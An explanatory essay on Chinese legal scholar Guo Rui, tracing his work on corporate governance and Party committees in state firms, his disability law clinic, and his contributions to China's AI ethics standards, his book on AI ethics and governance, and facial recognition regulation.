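# Guo Rui (郭锐): his career in corporate law, disability law and AI ethics

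## Who is Guo Rui, and what did he work on before AI?

Guo Rui (郭锐, also written Rui Guo) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on corporate law, disability law and the ethics of artificial intelligence. He was a professor at Renmin University of China's law school in Beijing, where he taught corporate law and led a disability law clinic. *Rui Guo*, a profile by the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies, lists him as a visiting scholar at Harvard for 2024–25 and refers to the Renmin post in the past tense. He also helped write China's first white paper on AI standardization, published in 2018. Guo Bing, the law professor who sued a Hangzhou safari park over facial recognition, is a different person.

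Before AI, his main subject was the Chinese company: who controls it, and how much the law has to do with that.

### Education and teachers

Guo earned an LL.B. and an LL.M. at the China University of Political Science and Law, then a second LL.M. (2005) and an S.J.D. (2013) at Harvard Law School. The Harvard dates come from the byline of his essay about one of his teachers, *Guo Rui's Tribute to Professor William P. Alford* (2020). His published profiles list no dates for the Chinese degrees.

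The S.J.D., or Doctor of Juridical Science, is Harvard's research doctorate for people who intend to become legal academics. It is closer to a Ph.D. than to the J.D. that American lawyers take before they practise. Candidates write a dissertation and study several fields under faculty members. For example, Harvard Law School's *Shengdong Guo*, the page of a different candidate with the same surname, lists a dissertation on constitutional theory, a principal supervisor for Chinese public law, and another professor for constitutional development.

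The Fairbank Center, the Future Forum (in *The Youth Council (Honorary)*) and the privacy professionals' association IAPP (in *Rui Guo*) have all published biographies of Guo Rui, but none gives the title of his dissertation or says when he joined Renmin. He signed an article as an associate professor there in 2016 and held the same rank in December 2020, and IAPP still listed him at that rank as a speaker at a 2023 event.

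In *Legal Challenges in the Age of AI and U.S.–China Relations*, an autumn 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, Guo singles out three people he worked with at Harvard. William Alford is a specialist in Chinese law who chairs the law school's Project on Disability. Duncan Kennedy is a leading figure in critical legal studies, a movement that looks for political choices in legal rules that seem neutral. Reinier Kraakman is among the most cited scholars of corporate law. Guo says that all three compared legal systems but had different political outlooks. He considers this a benefit, because he now imagines readers from different fields examining his work and does not expect an easy answer.

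Kraakman and Kennedy both clearly influenced Guo's writing. His main argument about Chinese companies contradicts a theory that Kraakman helped develop, and he makes part of that argument using Kennedy's methods.

### Corporatization as a political project

Under central planning, Chinese state enterprises followed state plans and had no shareholders. Corporatization turns such an enterprise into a company with shares, a board and shareholder meetings, though the state may keep control. China adopted its first national Company Law in December 1993 and rewrote most of it in 2005. Wang (2014), in *The Political Logic of Corporate Governance in China's State-Owned Enterprises*, notes that the 2005 version dropped most of the restrictive rules inherited from the planned economy.

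Many observers saw all this as China catching up. In Guo's account of the conventional wisdom, China was reforming towards a market and liberal democracy, and it needed corporate law because a market needs market entities, which a Soviet-style planning system lacks. Kraakman and Henry Hansmann went further in "The End of History for Corporate Law", arguing that company laws around the world are converging on a single model that puts shareholders first. The Chinese statute looks like good evidence for their view. Wang finds in it the five features that Kraakman and others treat as the core of the corporate form: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by those who put in the capital.

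Guo told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that China's corporate code is very much like the law of Delaware, the American state whose company law is the usual benchmark, but that a very different logic happens to have produced the similar wording. In his account, the central government was bargaining with local governments, Party organs and other state bodies over who would control assets and make decisions, and corporatization was the political project through which they reorganised that control. This process produced boards, shareholder meetings and the place of the Party committee, the Communist Party's body inside the firm. He says that none of them functions as its counterpart in a Delaware company would lead one to expect, and that Chinese stock markets also work under different incentives.

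The disagreement matters most for the Party committee. Guo calls Chinese corporate governance "the intended product of a distinct political process". He makes no forecast, but his view implies that the committee should survive the arrival of boards and stock listings, and may well grow stronger alongside them. Someone who thinks China set out to copy the Western corporation and has got partway would see a strong committee as an anomaly and expect it to weaken as the copying proceeds.

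Later events have supported his view over the expectation that the Party committee would wither. Tang and Hao, in *建构中国特色现代企业治理制度的新型理论范式*, an article on a new theory of corporate governance "with Chinese characteristics", quote Xi Jinping telling a national conference in 2016 that China's modern state-firm system is distinctive because it builds Party leadership into every part of governance. Policy followed the speech. State firms must now write Party work into their charters, and the Party organisation must discuss major decisions beforehand, according to Gao, Guo and Xue (2023) in *党组织提高国有企业内部治理效能的理论逻辑、现实约束及突破路径*, a study of how Party organisations affect the running of state firms. (This Guo is Guo Chuanzi, not Guo Rui.)

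In a hypothetical case, a state-owned electricity company has listed its shares, with the state holding 60 per cent and private investors the rest, and its managers want to buy a coal mine. The formal procedure would be familiar to a Delaware lawyer. Management prepares the deal, the board votes on it, and the shareholders also vote if the charter requires it. In practice, the Party committee considers the purchase before the board does. The directors also have obligations to the Party because, as Wang describes, it controls senior appointments in state firms, and every Party member in the company must follow the Party line.

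Suppose the committee prefers a wind farm for reasons of national energy policy, and the board then votes for it. An analyst of the catching-up school would report that the board lacks independence and recommend keeping the committee out. Guo would reply that the system is designed to work this way and that the analyst is wrong to call it a defect. Guo leaves a harder question unanswered, which is why the Party-state has a board at all. Wang argues that state firms have a legal structure and a political one, and that the legal one gives private and foreign investors a commitment they can believe. Without it, the firm would resemble a government department, and the holders of the other 40 per cent would be unlikely to buy shares.

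### How far the design was a design

Guo sets out the thesis in a few paragraphs of an interview, without dated episodes or named firms, and it depends heavily on the word "intended". A 2016 speech is weak evidence of what legislators wanted in 1993, though it is strong evidence of what China's leaders wanted when it was given. In *From Party Policy to Law*, a 2026 history of the Party's role in state firms, Zeng describes 1977 to 1992 as a period of retreat for the Party, so someone watching in 1992 had decent grounds to expect the committees to fade. Guo's own account also contains a tension, because if the central government had to bargain with provinces and Party organs, the outcome may be a compromise that none of them had planned.

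In *Beyond Ownership*, Milhaupt and Zheng (2014) argue that the Chinese state has less control over its own firms than its shareholding suggests, and more control over private ones. State-owned companies pay the state little or nothing in dividends, and the state often fails to get them to carry out its major operational and policy decisions. They explain Chinese state capitalism by capture, meaning that large firms of every kind prosper by getting close to officials and collecting favours. If they are right, the phrase "Party-state strategy" overstates the centre's control. Guo's account of bargaining is compatible with some of their argument if one counts firms among the bargainers, which he does not do in the interview.

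Others doubt that the pattern began with the Party. Howson (2018), in *Understanding China's Modern Corporations and Corporate Groups Through Their 19th Century Precursors*, traces "corporatization without privatization" back to late Qing dynasty firms that merchants financed and ran under official supervision. He explains the pattern by path dependency and attributes much less of it to intention than Guo does.

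In his thesis, Guo explains what the institutions are for, without defending the system. Whether those institutions treat people fairly is a separate question, on which he had already published a sharp criticism of Chinese company law. Other Chinese scholars do defend the system. Jiang (2017), in *走向“政治性公司法”* ("Towards a 'Political Company Law'"), argues that the public character of state firms justifies the Party's part in governing them, though he warns that it should not slow the business down or add needless cost.

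### How a rule that permits can also compel

In *商事组织法中的强制性和任意性规范* ("Mandatory and Default Rules in the Law of Business Organizations"), an article in the Chinese journal *Global Law Review*, Guo (2016) criticized the assumption that default rules promote freedom and mandatory rules restrict it. Parties must obey mandatory rules, while default rules apply only if the parties have not agreed on something else. Scholars had relied on this assumption when they praised China's 2005 revision of its Company Law for widening the room for default rules.

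The assumption is based on a theory from law and economics that treats a company as a bundle of contracts. In principle, investors and managers could negotiate every term of their relationship. Company law provides standard terms so that they don't have to, and because they may reject any term they dislike, the terms they keep count as their choice. Guo quotes Hansmann and Kraakman for this view of company law as a set of implied contract terms.

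He counters it with the work of the American legal realists of the early twentieth century. Robert Hale had argued that when a government protects property, it forces everyone except the owner to keep off. Wesley Hohfeld had shown that every legal advantage one person holds is a disadvantage for somebody else. The law therefore affects people even when legislators do nothing. If no statute or court deals with tall buildings, the owner of a plot may build one, and the neighbour has to accept the loss of daylight. Kennedy added the idea of "ground rules", the background law that determines what options people have before they start to bargain. In his example of a strike, how long workers can hold out depends on whether they can live without wages, which depends on property law and on whether the state pays them a minimum income.

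Guo then applies Hohfeld's scheme to the boards of Chinese listed companies, where one dominant shareholder is common and is often the state. The Company Law lets shareholders write the board's powers into the charter, which looks like freedom for all of them. He sorts out what each side really holds:

| Dominant shareholder | Small shareholder | What it means for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The dominant holder can call for a meeting to replace directors or amend the charter, and the small holder must accept the notice |
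| Liberty | No right | The dominant holder may propose changes or not, and the small holder cannot insist |
| Power | Liability | The dominant holder can carry the change, and it then binds the small holder |
| Immunity | Disability | The small holder cannot carry a change, so the dominant holder need not fear one |

Guo concludes that the effect on small shareholders is the same as if the statute had openly cut back their rights. He considers the obvious remedy, a charter provision requiring directors to protect minority investors, but the dominant shareholder could vote to remove it. The minority would need a second layer of clauses to prevent that, and Guo says no listed Chinese company had ever adopted such a scheme.

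A defender of the contract theory could answer that nobody forces people to buy these shares, and that buyers presumably pay less for them. Guo does not address the price, but he uses Kennedy's ground rules to explain the choice. He argues that small investors may well prefer a company with one dominant owner because the available alternative is worse. His example is Northeast Expressway, a listed company once held up as a model of balance, where any two of the three largest shareholders could outweigh the third. Its board elections turned into fights for control, which hurt the small shareholders. Investors therefore choose companies with a dominant owner to avoid such fights, and their choice helps to keep that dominance in place.

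His remedy was more mandatory law. He wanted the statute to fix the board's powers and its duties to shareholders, limit majority votes that change them, require a very large majority for deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, and let a class of shareholders veto decisions that affect it. He cited American law in support, saying that there the charter cannot strip the board of its authority and courts hold directors to their duties. This is the weaker part of his case, as he partly admits, because American investors also have efficient courts and can sue on the company's behalf, so the mandatory rules may not be what protects them.

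But he did not want China to copy American law wholesale. He wrote that Russia and other countries had tried this and failed because their courts and officials could not do the work that a statute full of default rules leaves to them. He favoured a "self-enforcing" law, which uses mandatory rules wherever local institutions are too weak to support default ones. The idea came from his teacher Kraakman, who had developed it with Bernard Black in the 1990s, so Guo disagreed with him only in part.

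In a 2025 interview, Guo described the Chinese code as "very much like" Delaware's, but his 2016 article stressed a large difference over the board, the institution at issue. The two statements are consistent only if "very much like" refers to vocabulary and general structure, and not to the rules that decide who wins a dispute inside the company.

### Law as a contested field

Guo told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that he sees law as "a contested field", in which political, economic and moral projects are constantly being negotiated. He applies this idea in his article on boards, which he ends by asking legislators to acknowledge the real conflict openly, say whose freedom they are restricting and for whose benefit, and justify that to citizens. On this view, a legislature that enacts only default rules still takes a side, but without explaining why.

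Guo's case for comparing legal systems comes from his own education. Legal education in China, he says, is closely tied to state-building, economic development and social stability. At Harvard he encountered constitutionalism, individual rights and adversarial argument. While he was a student there, the law school revised its first-year curriculum and added classes on comparative law and Chinese law. In one of them, he noticed that the American students' questions and answers both came from American life. He concluded that people from different systems disagree "about which questions are thinkable" as well as about the answers.

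Two lawyers can compare answers only after they have agreed on a question. Someone who asks why Chinese boards are not more independent has already assumed that independence is what a board is for, and Guo's work on corporatization tries to reopen that assumption. He says that many Chinese students never encounter information and debates that Americans take for granted, and that the reverse is also true. He does not claim that comparison settles anything, but he hopes law can become a language in which such differences in background are at least visible.

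### Teaching and the disability law clinic

He tried this out in a joint class for Harvard and Renmin students, which he says he and Alford taught for many years. The Harvard students negotiated for the Chinese government and the Renmin students represented the United States, in disputes of the kind that go to the World Trade Organization. Each group had to find the best reasons for a position it might have dismissed at home.

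The rest of his teaching at Renmin was closer to his research. According to IAPP, he taught corporate governance, corporate social responsibility, financial regulation and a clinic on disability rights. The Fairbank Center also lists the ethics of AI among his subjects. He also directed a Center for Social Responsibility and Governance, according to the Future Forum.

By his own account, Guo was interested in large questions of political economy and never expected to work on disability law until the Harvard Law School Project on Disability drew him in. Disability law eventually took up a good part of his teaching time. He led a law-school clinic, a course in which students learn by working on real people's legal problems. The Fairbank Center calls the clinic "nationally influential", but his three profiles don't include any of its cases or the number of people it helped, so its influence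 is hard to judge.

As far as the record shows, Guo did not start Renmin's work on disability law. Harvard Law School says in an undated report that Alford went to Beijing for China's first conference on law and disability, where Renmin opened the country's first centre on the subject. The centre was to be a think tank and give legal aid. Estimates of the number of disabled people in China ran from 80 million to more than 130 million, with over 12 million of them in poverty. The law school credits Alford, Renmin, the China Disabled Persons' Federation and the Ford Foundation, and does not mention Guo. The tie between the two universities lasted, and Harvard Law School Project on Disability's *Fengming Cui*, the profile of its senior director for East Asia, also lists her as a senior fellow of the Renmin Disability Law Clinic and an adjunct professor at Renmin's law school.

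## How did he come to AI ethics, and what did he do in China's standards bodies?

Guo's published work moved from company boards to artificial intelligence in about two years. His article on mandatory and default rules came out in 2016. In January 2018 a Chinese government institute released a white paper on AI standards, for which Guo had written the part on safety, privacy and ethics. He then led a report on the ethical risks of AI, published in May 2019, and brought out a book on AI ethics in August 2020. The AI dates come from the author note released with the book.

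In his 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, Guo did not say how or why he moved into AI. He did explain what drew him into disability law, and said that moving between fields gives him a fuller understanding.

Guo probably came to AI ethics from corporate law through his interest in corporate social responsibility, though this is an inference. IAPP describes his research as focusing on "social responsibility and governance issues in modern society", which covers both a company's duties to small investors and a software firm's duties to its users. In the interview, Guo lists managing algorithmic risks and protecting vulnerable groups from automated harms among responsibilities that corporations have never had before. But he said that seven years after the white paper, so it may reflect his later views more than his original motives. He may also have started for a more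 practical reason. The Chinese government published a national AI plan in 2017 that relied heavily on technical standards, Renmin joined the effort to draft them, and the effort needed someone to write the part about law and ethics.

### Who sets AI standards in China

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees national technical standards and is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency under China's cabinet. One of the specialist committees for particular fields, the National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee, has a sub-committee for AI. According to a translator's note in CESI (2021), a later white paper on the same subject, SAC also set up a National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Working Group (the AI Working Group) in 2018.

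CESI, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, is a think tank under a different part of government, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It compiled the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018) with guidance from an SAC department. The preface describes existing standards work as scattered among fields and unable to support AI as a whole. The white paper covers the work of five separate national committees, including those for information security and intelligent transport.

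Guo led the Working Group's research on social ethics and was a member of the AI sub-committee. The Working Group role mattered more for his work, because the 2019 report came out under that group's name.

### White papers, standards and laws

None of these bodies passes laws, but Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) explain in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that many Chinese technical standards work rather like regulation. They set detailed requirements, often to fill in a more general law, and auditors can check a company against them even where they are not formally binding.

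A white paper comes earlier in the process. Suppose a company sells universities software that ranks applicants, and the software marks women down. If a law forbids this, the company can face a penalty. If a standard requires testing for bias, an auditor can report that the company skipped the test, and customers may go elsewhere. If only a white paper or research report recommends testing, the company can ignore it without breaking any rule, even if the document carries a state body's name.

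CESI's drafters called their document an "initial link" between the technology, the industry and standardization, and promised to keep revising it. Its practical purpose was to set an agenda. According to Ding and colleagues, it lists 23 standards that China urgently needed, and an appendix covers about 200 that already existed or were on the way. Safety and ethics form a category that applies to all the others, from basic terminology to finished products. The plan therefore included Guo's subject, but it did not specify what any ethics standard would require.

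### What Guo wrote in the 2018 white paper

The contributors' page in the Chinese original of CESI's 2018 white paper, *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）*, lists thirty organisations and no individuals. Renmin is one of five universities listed, and most of the other organisations are companies, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. The evidence that Guo wrote the ethics section is therefore his own author note. Harvard and the Future Forum also credit him with work on the white paper, but don't say which part he wrote.

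DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), by Jeffrey Ding, gives the section in English. Guo begins with safety. A running AI system makes decisions without further instructions, and its designers may not foresee the results. He contrasts AI with nuclear technology, which requires expensive infrastructure, whereas anyone with the right skills can make an AI product on a computer, and its spread is hard to track. He argues that the older methods of control will therefore not work, and that regulators have to make sure the technology itself meets ethical requirements. A system's design goals should match the interests and morals of most people, which is close to what researchers now call alignment. The rules should also specify the rights and duties of developers, manufacturers, service providers and users.

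This argument applies better to the companies that helped draft the white paper than to the lone programmer in Guo's comparison. If officials cannot trace a program, they cannot check its ethics either. Guo partly anticipates this problem by calling for universal standards and more international cooperation, since the people working on one system may live in several countries. But common standards would still not affect somebody who chose to ignore them.

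One of the two main principles he then proposes, the principle of human interests, requires AI to serve human welfare, respect human rights and limit harm to society and the natural environment. His example is a university that uses machine learning to assess applicants. If past admissions favoured men, the software learns that preference from the records, and its own decisions are added to the records used to train later software. Without correction, the bias can grow with each round.

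The principle of liability requires a clear answer to who is responsible when something goes wrong. Guo divides it into a rule for developing the technology and a rule for using it. Developers should follow transparency, which means that people can find out how and why a system made a decision and where its data came from. Those who apply the technology should follow what he calls the consistency of rights and responsibilities. A business must keep proper records, accept supervision of its algorithm and submit to reasonable review. In return it may protect its core parameters as trade secrets. (Ding and colleagues count four principles here, and MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, an analysis by a German think tank on China, counts three, leaving out transparency.)

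Liability depends on transparency, which was hard to get. In its chapter on technology, the same white paper describes deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, as giving up interpretability for better results. Guo asks that people know why a neural network produced a particular output, but he offers no way to find out. Trade secrets also make transparency harder. In the admissions case, a rejected applicant might need the parameters that the company is entitled to withhold.

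Guo wrote that neither business nor government had fully put the consistency of rights and responsibilities into practice, that engineers tended to ignore ethics while building products, and that trade secret protection and transparency were out of balance. This criticism is unusually blunt for a document whose drafters wanted to win the "commanding heights" of industrial competition.

### Why consent was not enough

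The privacy part is the strongest, and it shows his background in corporate law most clearly. Data protection relied largely on users agreeing to terms. Guo objects that AI can work out facts that nobody agreed to disclose. For example, a shopper may let a store keep a list of her purchases without expecting it to infer that she is ill. Software can also use one person's behaviour and contacts to infer facts about friends, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to any terms.

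He therefore wanted laws and standards to regulate the collection and use of data directly, instead of relying on consent alone. He also wanted them to cover the inferences that AI draws, and to give designers practical procedures for protecting the people whose data they use. This closely resembles his 2016 argument about shareholders. In both cases, people's formal freedom to choose hides their unequal position, and he asks for mandatory rules to correct the inequality. Guo does not make this comparison himself, but it supports the idea that he brought his earlier concerns into his work on AI.

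His other, more experimental remedy was an "algorithmic agent" that could act for a person online, granting or refusing permission to use her data according to the situation. She would keep some control without having to read every set of terms. Guo does not say who would build the agent or what would ensure that it served her interests, and a company that profits from data would be a poor choice to build it.

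He also warned that AI makes it easier for the government to collect and use personal data, and that misuse by departments or individual officials deserved attention. He balanced this against the better public services such data could support, and proposed no separate check on the state. Ding and colleagues point out that the drafting did not include major civil society groups like those leading the same discussions in the United States. Such groups might have pressed harder on the risk of government misuse.

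### The 2019 report on ethical risk

Guo had a larger role in the second document, the *AI Ethical Risk Research Report*, which the AI Working Group published in May 2019. He led the drafting, according to his author note, whereas he had contributed only one section to the white paper, a long technical survey. The report was entirely about ethics, and IAPP says the national standardization body had commissioned it.

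His biographers do not describe the report's findings, but its title shifts the emphasis from principles to risk. The last chapter of the book he published fifteen months later does the same, covering indicators of ethical risk, best practice in managing it and ethics committees inside companies. Judging by its title and timing, the report was probably a step from the earlier work on principles to that chapter. In 2025 Guo told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that many AI principles deal only with specific issues and miss the bigger picture, and he counted himself among the people who had worked on such principles.

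### Did later rules use this work?

In April 2018 a Chinese delegation presented the white paper in Beijing at the first meeting of SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The delegation included academics from Renmin, but Ding and colleagues do not say whether Guo was one of them. SC 42's parent body said it would push for the committee to cover social questions such as algorithmic bias.

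In China, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and several other agencies followed in 2020 with an official plan, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*. Its translators describe it as a call for standards across basic and applied AI, with particular detail on language and speech. CESI had proposed this kind of system two years earlier. The plan is better evidence for the influence of the white paper as a whole than for the influence of Guo's section.

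In 2019, the year of Guo's report, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a more authoritative text on ethics, eight governance principles for "responsible AI". A different expert group drafted them, and MERICS called them the most official statement of China's approach at the time. When a national committee published its Ethical Norms for AI in September 2021, it named two documents in the introduction as their basis, the 2017 national plan and the ministry's principles (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2021). The norms' six basic requirements include human welfare, privacy and responsibility, all of which Guo had covered in 2018. But these themes are common in AI ethics everywhere, so the overlap is weak evidence that the committee borrowed from him.

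A separate national standards committee, TC 260, also produced guidelines on the "ethical security risks" of AI, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. The guidelines cover preventing these risks from research and design through to use by customers. SESEC says that TC 260 based them on Chinese laws, regulations and social values. SESEC does not mention Guo's report.

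Since then China has moved from advice towards obligation. Under the draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems must set up ethics review committees or pay outsiders to do the reviewing. The government released a final trial version in April 2026. Guo had already written about company ethics committees in 2020, but the purpose of the reviews differs somewhat from the one he gave in the white paper. In 2018 he wrote of human welfare and the morals of most people, whereas the draft's translators say reviewers must confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

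Guo was therefore early to AI ethics, and he helped put it on the agenda of China's standards bodies. No one has proven that his drafting led directly to a binding rule.

### His other posts in China

Guo held several other positions while he was doing this work.

| Role | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Director, Center for Social Responsibility and Governance, Renmin | Guo's author note | September 2020 |
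| Researcher, Institute of Law and Technology, Renmin | Guo's author note | September 2020 |
| Member, national standards committee on user interfaces | Guo's author note, Chinese version only | September 2020 |
| Honorary member, Youth Council | Future Forum | Undated |

It is less certain whether he still holds his positions in the AI bodies. IAPP still listed him as leader of the ethics standard-setting group for a 2023 event. The Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies describes him as a current member of the AI sub-committee in its 2024–25 profile, but the wording is nearly the same as in the 2020 author note, so the Center may have copied it from an older biography. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's introduction to him in autumn 2025 mentions his contribution to China's AI standards but no current seat. Without more recent confirmation, it is safer to say that he was a member of the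 sub-committee in 2020 and may since have left.

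## What did he argue about AI while he was at Renmin?

Guo's main work on AI from his Renmin years is a book, *人工智能的伦理和治理* ("The Ethics and Governance of AI"), which Law Press published in August 2020. The 212-page book belongs to a Renmin series on the future of the rule of law. Guo starts with a general claim about what makes AI different, applies it to seven cases, and ends by proposing what he calls ethical risk management. In 2021 he and Yan Luo, a lawyer in Beijing, published an article on facial recognition, which the book also covers.

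### A tool that takes part in decisions

Guo's general claim is about what he calls the "autonomy" of AI. A hammer or a spreadsheet carries out what its user has already decided. According to the summary published with Guo's book, AI differs in kind from such tools because it is deeply involved in the decision itself. The technology may have features that give it a part in the decision, or society may give it a role when putting it to use, and neither requires the machine to have a will of its own.

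A bank might buy software that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100. If loan officers read the score along with the rest of the file and often disagree with it, the software is still close to an ordinary tool. But if the bank orders them to refuse everyone below 60, the software in effect decides who gets a loan, even though its code is the same.

The social route is a problem for Guo because it also covers things that are not AI. A printed table of points would determine the outcome just as much if the officers had to obey it, and few people would call that a new kind of technology. To show a difference in kind, he also needs the technical route, especially his 2018 point that a system's designers may not foresee what it does. The social route is still useful in practice, because a bank that has given software too large a role can reduce that role without waiting for better software.

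Guo says that AI's role in human decisions causes both short-term and long-term ethical problems, and that no single discipline had covered them. Most of his cases concern systems that companies and governments were already using in 2020. In the chapter on courts, he also considers whether algorithms will eventually replace judging altogether.

### The trouble with moral algorithms

One way to handle machines that take part in decisions is to write ethical rules into their software so that they choose well. Guo calls this the "moral algorithm" and devotes part of his introduction to its defects. Before that, he discusses the state of human ethics, including a "crisis of ethical knowledge" and what he calls the ultimate dilemma of AI ethics.

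Guo's chapter on self-driving cars covers the trolley problem, in which a car's brakes fail and it must hit one group of people or another. A court would judge a human driver's split-second reaction afterwards, but a programmer has to choose in advance for every car the company sells. Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades without agreeing. Guo also asks who is responsible once a machine has decided. Solving the trolley problem would not answer that question, because somebody would still have to compensate the injured.

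Rules can also defeat their own purpose when a machine follows them literally. Guo named a 2021 online lecture on AI ethics and governance at Hong Kong Baptist University *The Remorse of King Midas*, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

Engineers still can't leave morality out. A car with no rule about pedestrians will still do something when one steps into the road, and its makers will have chosen that outcome by neglect. Guo had made the same point in 2016 about legislators who do nothing. The defects of moral algorithms are a good reason to want something more, but not to give up on programming safe behaviour.

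### The case of the news feed

Guo's chapter on recommendation systems, "The Attentiveness and Betrayal of Algorithms", uses Toutiao, the news app owned by ByteDance, as its main example. Such an app records which stories a reader opens, predicts which ones she will open next, and puts those at the top of her feed. It then uses her new clicks to make the next prediction. The software does the work of a newspaper editor choosing the front page, but it chooses a separate page for each reader, which is a clear example of a machine taking part in a decision.

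Toutiao was already notorious when Guo wrote. On 18 September 2017 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, attacked the app's algorithm for spreading "uncivilised content" through clickbait, as Laskai recounts in *Arguing with Robots*. The app had about 120 million daily active users and had recently been fined several times for vulgar material.

Guo ends his chapter by discussing algorithms and the diversity of society. The concern about diversity and the newspaper's complaint need different remedies. Toutiao could satisfy the *People's Daily* by filtering out the models in skimpy clothes, but a feed made up entirely of approved news would still lack diversity if it showed each reader a hundred stories on one subject.

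China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, about a year and a half after the book. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other departments. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) notes that the final text involved more agencies in enforcement than the draft had, including the industry ministry. Platforms must now give users a convenient way to turn recommendations off. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese article translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this requirement as a world first.

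An off switch helps the readers who use it but does much less for diversity, which depends on what millions of other people are reading. In 2018, Guo criticized consent in privacy law on similar grounds, arguing that one person's choice does not protect others.

His other cases are targeted marketing (including charging loyal customers more), fraud and credit control in finance, self-driving cars, sex robots, public decision-making, and courts. In several of them, he criticizes the people who trust the system as much as the system itself. He calls AI risk control in finance overconfident and contrasts the limits of technology with what society can do. The chapter on public decisions, "The Siren Song in the Ear of Power", covers predictive policing and facial recognition and ends with a discussion of how to escape a habit of "simplification".

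### Ethical risk management

In the last chapter, Guo gives his own answer, ethical risk management, which means identifying, measuring and reducing the ethical harms of an AI system for as long as it runs. The chapter covers indicators, best practice and company ethics committees.

In a hypothetical example of how the pieces might fit together, the company behind the news feed measures how much of each reader's feed comes from one subject and sets a ceiling. Engineers check the figure every month and adjust the ranking when too many readers go over. An ethics committee then reviews whether the adjustment worked and whether the ceiling was sensible. The main advantage over a moral algorithm is that nobody has to program a theory of what people ought to read. People can often agree that a particular harm is growing even if they disagree about the good life.

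Choosing the indicator still requires a moral judgement, however, and a company that counts the subjects of its stories may fail to notice that they all take the same point of view. Staff who earn bonuses for improving a number also tend to find ways to do so without improving what it is meant to measure. Some of Guo's cases are hard to measure at all, such as sex robots, which he discusses partly as a question of masters and slaves.

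The general approach has since become common in China. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI Risk Governance Report"), which offers industry a framework for identifying, assessing and responding to risks. The institute says it drew on international experience and Chinese business practice. Risk management is also standard in banking and engineering, so the similarity is weak evidence that Guo influenced the report.

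### Facial recognition and the state-owned firm

Guo and Luo wrote about facial recognition, a technology whose users include the state, in "Facial Recognition in China: Current Status, Comparative Approach and the Road Ahead", published in the University of Pennsylvania Journal of Law and Social Change (2021). Luo is a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling who, according to DigiChina's *Yan Luo*, advises multinational companies on Chinese data and cybersecurity rules.

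Facial recognition was advancing quickly at the time. CSIS's *Coming into Focus* describes a Chinese system, introduced in February 2020, that could recognise people wearing masks with only slightly lower accuracy. Lee and Zhou (2025), in *FRT Regulation in China*, cite Luo and Guo on the growing number of state-owned enterprises that record people's faces while providing telecommunications, banking, transport and other services.

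These are the kind of firms whose boards and Party committees Guo had studied earlier, and their customers often have no alternative. A commuter who dislikes the cameras still has to get to work, whereas a visitor to a safari park can go somewhere else. In *Artificial Intelligence 2021 China*, a guide Guo did not work on, Luo and Yu (2021) doubted that the rules on biometric data could be enforced against government agencies or state-owned providers of essential services. People could seldom opt out and had trouble obtaining relief if something went wrong. The existing rules generally encouraged the public sector to use the technology more.

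Chinese law was changing as the article came out. According to Lee and Zhou, no Chinese law regulated facial recognition before the Civil Code of 2020, which set general rules requiring informed consent and a limited purpose for the use of personal information. In 2021 the Supreme People's Court confirmed that these rules cover faces, and the new Personal Information Protection Law required separate consent for biometric data. But both the court's rules and the new law make exceptions for public security, and Lee and Zhou object that "public security" has no clear limit. Some local governments, for example, require hotels to scan guests' faces and check them against a police database.

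Two lawsuits show how much the operator matters. Guo Bing won his case against the Hangzhou safari park on appeal in April 2021, but another law professor failed to stop face scanning in Beijing's metro stations.

In *Lifting the Veil of Mystery in Facial Recognition Privacy Protection*, Luo and Guo also compare China with the European Union and the United States, in the private sector only. They find that the European Union treats control over one's facial data as a fundamental right, the United States puts the free flow of information first, and China concentrates on what data processors do. The Chinese approach can produce very detailed duties, but it is weak where the rules exempt a processor.

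### The measures of March 2025

China issued its first national regulation devoted to the security of facial recognition in March 2025, and it took effect on 1 June. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English version, *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). The measures apply to any organisation that decides for itself why and how to process faces, and they contain no general exemption for state-owned companies.

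| Issue | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a scan | The organisation must offer another reasonable and convenient way to prove identity | Other national rules on identity checks take priority |
| Consent | It must be separate, voluntary and easy to withdraw | It matters only where consent is the legal ground for the processing |
| Storage | Face data stay on the device and do not travel over the internet | Separate consent or another law can permit transfer |
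| Public places | Cameras must be necessary for public security and have clear signs | The measures do not define public security |
| Oversight | The organisation must register with the authorities within 30 working days | The duty begins at 100,000 stored faces |

The rule on refusing a scan is the most relevant to the practice that Luo and Guo described. A woman who wants a phone contract from a state-owned operator can now refuse a face scan, and the operator must verify her identity another way. But if a national regulation requires a face scan for phone contracts, that regulation prevails and she must accept the scan to get one. How much the right protects her therefore depends on rules outside the measures, many of which serve the state's interest in identifying its citizens.

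The measures make less progress on relief. People can complain to the authorities, who must deal with the complaint promptly and report the result. The measures set no new penalties and refer to existing law. Lee and Zhou explain that under that law, a private company that misuses data faces civil and administrative liability, while a state agency faces only administrative liability.

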